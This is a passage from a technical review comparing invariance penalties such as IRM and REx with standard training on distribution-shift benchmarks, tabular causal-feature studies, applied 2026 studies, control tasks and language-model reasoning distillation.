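| Group DRO | 9.9 | 13.0 |
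| IRMv1 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| Fishr | 9.9 | 22.6 |

The combined rule chose better models, but all of them were still far worse than guessing. It also lowered IRMv1's accuracy when either of the other two domains was the test domain, from about 72% to 67% in one case and 65% in the other. On camera-trap photographs, the rule raised the lowest accuracy across test locations by 0 to 3.1 points. Similar gains on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, are less informative because the researchers used validation data from the test domain. Wald and colleagues' evidence for using calibration error as a guide also comes from Coloured MNIST.

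Another option is to choose the settings on a related task. In their experiments with simulated robots, Krueger and colleagues chose the penalty's weight and starting time on a pole-swinging task, then used the same settings for walking and for spinning an object with a finger. This avoids tuning on the final test but assumes that the tasks need similar settings.

A small labelled sample from the test domain would make λ much easier to choose. But one can also use that sample to refit the last layer directly, so a penalty is worth using only if it outperforms this simpler method.

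## Results on benchmarks, real data and language models

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Coloured MNIST so that ERM would fail on it. Most datasets were not designed this way, so ERM may do well on them. A fair comparison has to give every method the same network, data and tuning effort, because these can affect accuracy more than the penalty does.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test bed for this purpose, DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020), with seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden domain. They ran the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. On the five datasets not based on MNIST, they fine-tuned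 a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the same data augmentation for every method.

They used three rules to choose among the 20 models: accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, on a left-out training domain, or on examples from the test domain. They don't consider the last rule valid for benchmarking, since it uses data that a real user would not have. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the first rule. The V-REx results come from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which covers only the four datasets that need the least compute and copies its ERM and IRM figures from DomainBed.

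| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | How often the colour is wrong | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.0 | – |
| VLCS | Source collection of the photographs | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 77.9 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | Artistic style | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 85.8 ± 0.6 |
| Office-Home | Style of the picture | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 66.7 ± 0.5 |
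| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 47.9 ± 0.7 | – |
| DomainNet | Style of the picture | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | – |

No method averaged more than one point above ERM across the seven datasets under any selection rule. IRM averaged 66.0%, one point below ERM, but the gap shrinks to 0.2 points (71.1% for IRM and 71.3% for ERM) when DomainNet is excluded.

ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made this comparison. They suspect that the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and say other methods might improve with the same treatment. REx's accuracy on PACS, for example, rose from 71.1% in earlier published results to 85.8% in DomainBed. That gain of almost 15 points is far larger than any difference between ERM, IRM and V-REx in the table.

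### Why Coloured MNIST scores look like guessing

An accuracy of 52% on a task with two classes looks like guessing, but no network in this comparison was guessing. The figure is an average over three test domains, and ERM did well in two of them:

| Colour wrong in test domain | Colour wrong in training domains | Colour wrong in pooled training data | ERM | IRM | ERM, chosen on test domain | IRM, chosen on test domain |
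|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% and 90% | 55% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 20% | 10% and 90% | 50% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 90% | 10% and 20% | 15% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

In the first two rows, the training domains include the one with reversed colours, so colour carries little or no information in the pooled data and ERM learns the digit without any penalty. In the last row, which is the original task, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the held-out training examples, so the first selection rule picks networks that rely on colour, whichever method trained them.

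When the researchers chose the settings on the test domain, IRM reached 65.2% in the last row and ERM 30.0%. The penalty can therefore produce a good network, but validation on the training domains does not select it. Holding out a training domain for validation did not help either, and lowered the three-domain average to 34.2% for ERM and 36.3% for IRM. With two training domains, holding one out leaves only one for training, so IRM has no differences between domains to learn from.

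Selecting models on the test domain also puts IRM slightly ahead of ERM in average accuracy over all seven datasets, by 69.2% to 68.9%. This lead comes from Coloured MNIST, and on the other six datasets IRM's average is about 1.8 points lower than ERM's.

### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Coloured MNIST is the only one of their datasets where the domain clearly affects how images relate to labels. In the others, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. This is close to covariate shift, where the IRM objective gives no reason to prefer a different predictor from ERM's. A tie between the two methods on PACS is therefore weak evidence about whether IRM can remove a spurious feature.

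*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar distinction from the OoDBench+ framework. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data do not cover, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data weakens or reverses. A model trained on photographs and tested on sketches faces mainly a diversity shift, while Coloured MNIST has a correlation shift.

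Different remedies may suit the two kinds of shift. For example, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed connected regions from 40 regression datasets and tested models on those regions. A model made of smooth curves lost significantly less accuracy there than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. The smooth model needed no domain labels or invariance penalty.

Even a correlation shift can be too small to reveal an advantage. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, suppose that a classifier follows the colour signal on a random share q of examples and the digit signal on the rest. Its accuracy is 75 + 10q per cent in the pooled training domains and 75 + (25 − 100β)q per cent in a test domain where the colour is wrong with probability β:

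| Share of examples on which the classifier follows colour | Training | Test, β = 0.2 | Test, β = 0.3 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

If β is below 0.25, the classifiers that are more accurate in training are also more accurate in the test domain, so ERM should do better. Above 0.25, the order reverses. This suggests checking any benchmark by training many models and measuring whether higher accuracy in the training domains goes with higher accuracy in the test domain. If it does, using every predictive feature helps on that benchmark, so it cannot show the benefit of dropping a spurious one. It may still be a realistic test, since many real shifts could be this mild.

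Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that some of their datasets reflect realistic needs. For example, someone who wants to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, a later benchmark, WILDS, covers real-world shifts in several kinds of data, including medical images, satellite images and text.

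Recent work on image benchmarks also makes more use of what a network learned before fine-tuning. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how a pretrained network represents images from PACS. Images of the same class from the training and test domains were scattered but still connected. After fine-tuning with ERM, the network placed many images in a central region where the classes were hard to tell apart.

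Their method therefore keeps the fine-tuned features close to the pretrained ones, uses strong augmentation, and makes the features of same-class pictures from different domains more similar. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on five benchmarks, even without domain labels. Pretraining can help because it may already have covered styles missing from the training domains, whereas an invariance penalty is based only on the differences between those domains.

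### Do causal features predict better in new domains?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal argument on tabular data about people. Their 16 tasks include predicting diabetes, income, unemployment, voting and death in hospital. Each dataset has natural domains, such as groups defined by self-reported race in the diabetes data.

The researchers sorted the features using published research, official sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that both affect the target and are affected by it, and features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. Where possible, they also identified anti-causal features, which are effects of the target.

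In the diabetes task, the causal features include education, sex, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can itself cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The sizes of the sets differ greatly:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
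| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each set of features, they trained tree-based models, neural networks and methods for distribution shift. They gave every method 50 tuning trials and chose models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results come from 42,000 models.

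In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the test domains, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well in every task as those with the smaller set of causal features. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the training to the test domain with all the features than with the causal features. It dropped less with the causal features only in the task of predicting death in hospital, where the causal model simply predicted the most common outcome.

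The differences in accuracy are sometimes small. In the diabetes task, all the models, including one that always makes the same prediction, have accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, so the task does little to distinguish the methods. The conclusions also hold for balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, so they do not depend only on how common one label is.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the target. Models using only these features did about as well as a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. Surprisingly, adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved test accuracy in all five tasks.

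Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and REx on the eight tasks that had at least two large enough training domains. Neither method improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models that used causal or arguably causal features in three tasks, and REx's in four. The two methods may have found similar features, or they may have had little predictive power. Choosing models by validation accuracy favours weak penalties, so these results do not show how well IRM or REx could perform with ideal settings.

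ICP returned causes in only one of six tasks, which fits its tendency to return none when its assumptions fail or the data are not informative enough.

To check the choice of features, the researchers removed causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets per task, and trained another 468,000 models for these checks. Hardly any subset significantly outperformed the full set. The exceptions came from one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Test accuracy rose when the researchers left out which skill the question tested, although the skill clearly affects the answer.

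### What the tabular results imply

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* is consistent with the theorems about causal predictors, which concern the worst case over arbitrarily strong interventions on the inputs. Nastl and Hardt argue that their datasets probably do not meet the theorems' assumptions. In their simulations, causal features gave the best test accuracy only after a strong shift. In the earlier example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂, predicting from both halved the error as long as the mechanism of X₂ stayed the same.

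*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) makes two objections to the study. First, non-causal features can have a stable relationship with the target, so it is unsurprising that a model with all the features does better. Second, several of the causal features have an unstable relationship with the target, and the study did not check for this before selecting them. If these objections are right, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail in these datasets, but do not test whether causal predictors work when the assumptions hold.

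The two papers agree on much of this and differ mainly in what a user should conclude. If the causes are incomplete or unstable in 16 ordinary datasets, knowing that a feature is a cause is weak evidence that a model should rely on it. Testing the feature's stability across domains is more directly useful and closer to what IRM and REx attempt.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest that ERM may succeed because the domains are positive reweightings of one another. They argue that the classifier with the lowest error in one such domain also has the lowest error in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, as in covariate shift, but not if they also depend on the label. In the two-bit task, all four combinations of signals occur with both labels in every domain, so each domain is a positive reweighting of the others. Yet the best classifier follows the colour signal at β = 0.1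 and predicts the opposite at β = 0.9.

They say it is up to supporters of causal methods to supply real datasets where these methods succeed. They suggest some candidates, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. They also point to promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo on camera-trap pictures and on a version of PACS with spurious features.

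### Applied studies from 2026

In drilling for oil, gas or geothermal energy, each well is a natural domain because it has its own rock, shape and equipment. A drill bit sometimes sticks and then spins much too fast, which can damage the equipment. Engineers measure this with the stick-slip index, the difference between the bit's highest and lowest speeds divided by its average speed. If the speed swings between 0 and 240 turns per minute around an average of 120, the index is 2.

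Sensors near the drill bit are expensive and cannot send detailed data to the surface in real time. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted the index from 60 seconds of surface measurements, such as torque and weight on the bit. They treated each well as a domain and tested on new wells. IRM performed 8% better than their baseline model, and a domain-adversarial method performed 10% better. The share of severe events detected rose from 20% to 60%.

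This is one of the more encouraging results for IRM on real data. Some differences between wells, such as the type of rock or wear on the bit, do not appear in the inputs, so the relationship between surface measurements and the index may change between wells. The researchers tuned the architecture with a grid search. The overall gain of 8% is small enough for differences in tuning to matter, but the gain on severe events is much larger. Even with IRM, fine-tuning on a few labelled examples from the new well improved performance further.

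*RMBRec* found that REx worked better than two IRM penalties in a recommender system. It treats each type of user behaviour, such as viewing a product, adding it to a cart or buying it, as a domain. All of these are evidence of a user's preferences, but people view many things they do not want. For each behaviour, the loss measures how well the model ranks products with a recorded interaction above other products. *RMBRec* applies the V-REx penalty to these losses.

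The full system beat earlier recommenders on three real datasets. It has a second component, which pulls the model's description of a user based on views or carts towards the one based on purchases, so the comparison measures both components together. The setting also differs from the usual test of REx, because the system has to predict purchases, which are one of the training domains. Views may be inherently harder to predict than purchases, in which case making the losses equal could make the model worse at predicting purchases.

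In image classification, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared IRM with ERM and other methods. They used Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and two versions of Spawrious, a set of synthetic pictures of dogs in which the link between breed and background changes. Their domains contained different proportions of each combination of label and misleading cue. The table shows accuracy on the worst such combination, in per cent:

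| Method | Sampling during training | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Random | 25.1 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| IRM | Equal numbers per domain | 64.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 35.2 |
| Domain-adversarial training | Equal numbers per domain | 66.4 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 55.4 |

IRM was far ahead of ERM on the first two datasets but almost 20 points behind it on the hard version of Spawrious. The paper's own method, which discourages the network from using the same parts of a picture as a second network trained to recognise the background, reached 66.3% on the hard version.

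The methods had the same search of 20 random settings, but ERM was not trained with equal sampling from each domain. This sampling can make rare combinations more common in training, which helps with or without a penalty. On Waterbirds, five methods that used it all scored between 84.4% and 85.6%. These similar scores suggest that the sampling explains much of their advantage over ERM, and running ERM with the same sampling would test this. Medina and colleagues also used average and worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, which requires labels for the misleading cue.

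### Control tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tests REx in this setting, using simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. The researchers hid part of the robot's state from the agent and added a spurious feature, a copy of a state variable multiplied by a factor that differs between domains. The copy is informative in each training domain, but its relationship with the reward changes from one domain to the next.

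With settings tuned on the pole-swinging task, REx outperformed both ERM and IRM on walking and on spinning an object, with ten runs on each task. The researchers suggest that REx's robustness to changes in the mix of inputs mattered more here than its weakness when some domains are noisier than others. Both kinds of difference arise naturally because an agent's behaviour affects which states it visits.

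A simple prediction problem shows that equal risk does not guarantee this outcome. Suppose the reward equals a state variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent observes this variable with added noise of variance 1, together with an exact copy multiplied by k. The training domains have k = 1 and k = 2, and the test domain has k = 3. The mean squared errors of three linear predictors are:

| Predictor | Weight on noisy variable | Weight on copy | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = 2 | Error at k = 3 |
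|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Equal risk (REx) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Noisy variable only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The REx predictor's values are too small at k = 1 and too large at k = 2 by the same proportion. The risks are equal, but the predictor relies on the copy even more than ERM does. A third training domain with a different k would rule out this predictor, for the same reason that the first theorem on REx needs three interventions per input. The robot experiments are therefore evidence that REx can work on such tasks, but their results do not follow from that theorem.

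### Language models

A language model that learns to solve a problem about money can still fail on a medical problem with the same logical structure. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, address this failure in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger model's written reasoning. They used mathematics, medicine, law and science as domains.

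GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of a problem, then wrote a version of the problem for each subject, with a worked solution. After filtering, 39,000 sets of four matching problems remained. The small model was LLaMA-2-7B, and the researchers trained only a compact set of added weights.

For each weight, their method, IGA, calculates the variance V of the gradients from the four versions of a problem and multiplies the average gradient by exp(−V/2). If all four gradients are 1, the variance is 0 and the update is unchanged. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1 but the variance is 4, so the update shrinks to about 14% of its original size.

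The researchers compared IGA with ERM, IRM and V-REx on reasoning tests that differ from the training data in subject or type of text. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Training method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| Average gradient on the four-subject data | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| IGA | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

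IRM and V-REx beat the ERM baseline by about two to five points. The method in the fourth row, taken from a separate experiment on the parts of IGA, is also a form of ERM, because following the average gradient minimises the average loss. It beats V-REx by more than five points on every test. If IRM and V-REx used the same four-subject data, their penalties made their results worse. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of the data. Either way, most of IGA's gain over the ERM baseline comes from the matching problems, and the change to the gradients adds about four points.

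Some of these figures also need replication. On each of the three tests, removing one step of IGA lowered accuracy by exactly 3.2 points, replacing the smooth weighting with an on-off rule lowered it by exactly 2.1, and pairing unrelated problems lowered it by exactly 5.8. Such exact agreement between tests is unusual when results vary by about half a point between runs.

IRM and V-REx also took longer to train, at 3.8 and 3.6 hours per pass through the data, compared with 2.3 for ERM.

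Cheng and colleagues found that how they split the data mattered more than whether they used ERM, IRM or V-REx. They normally kept all four versions of a problem in the same set, either training or test. When they let versions of the same problem appear in both sets, IGA's accuracy rose by about ten points, because the model had already been trained on problems with the same structure. A test on a new subject therefore has to use new problems as well.
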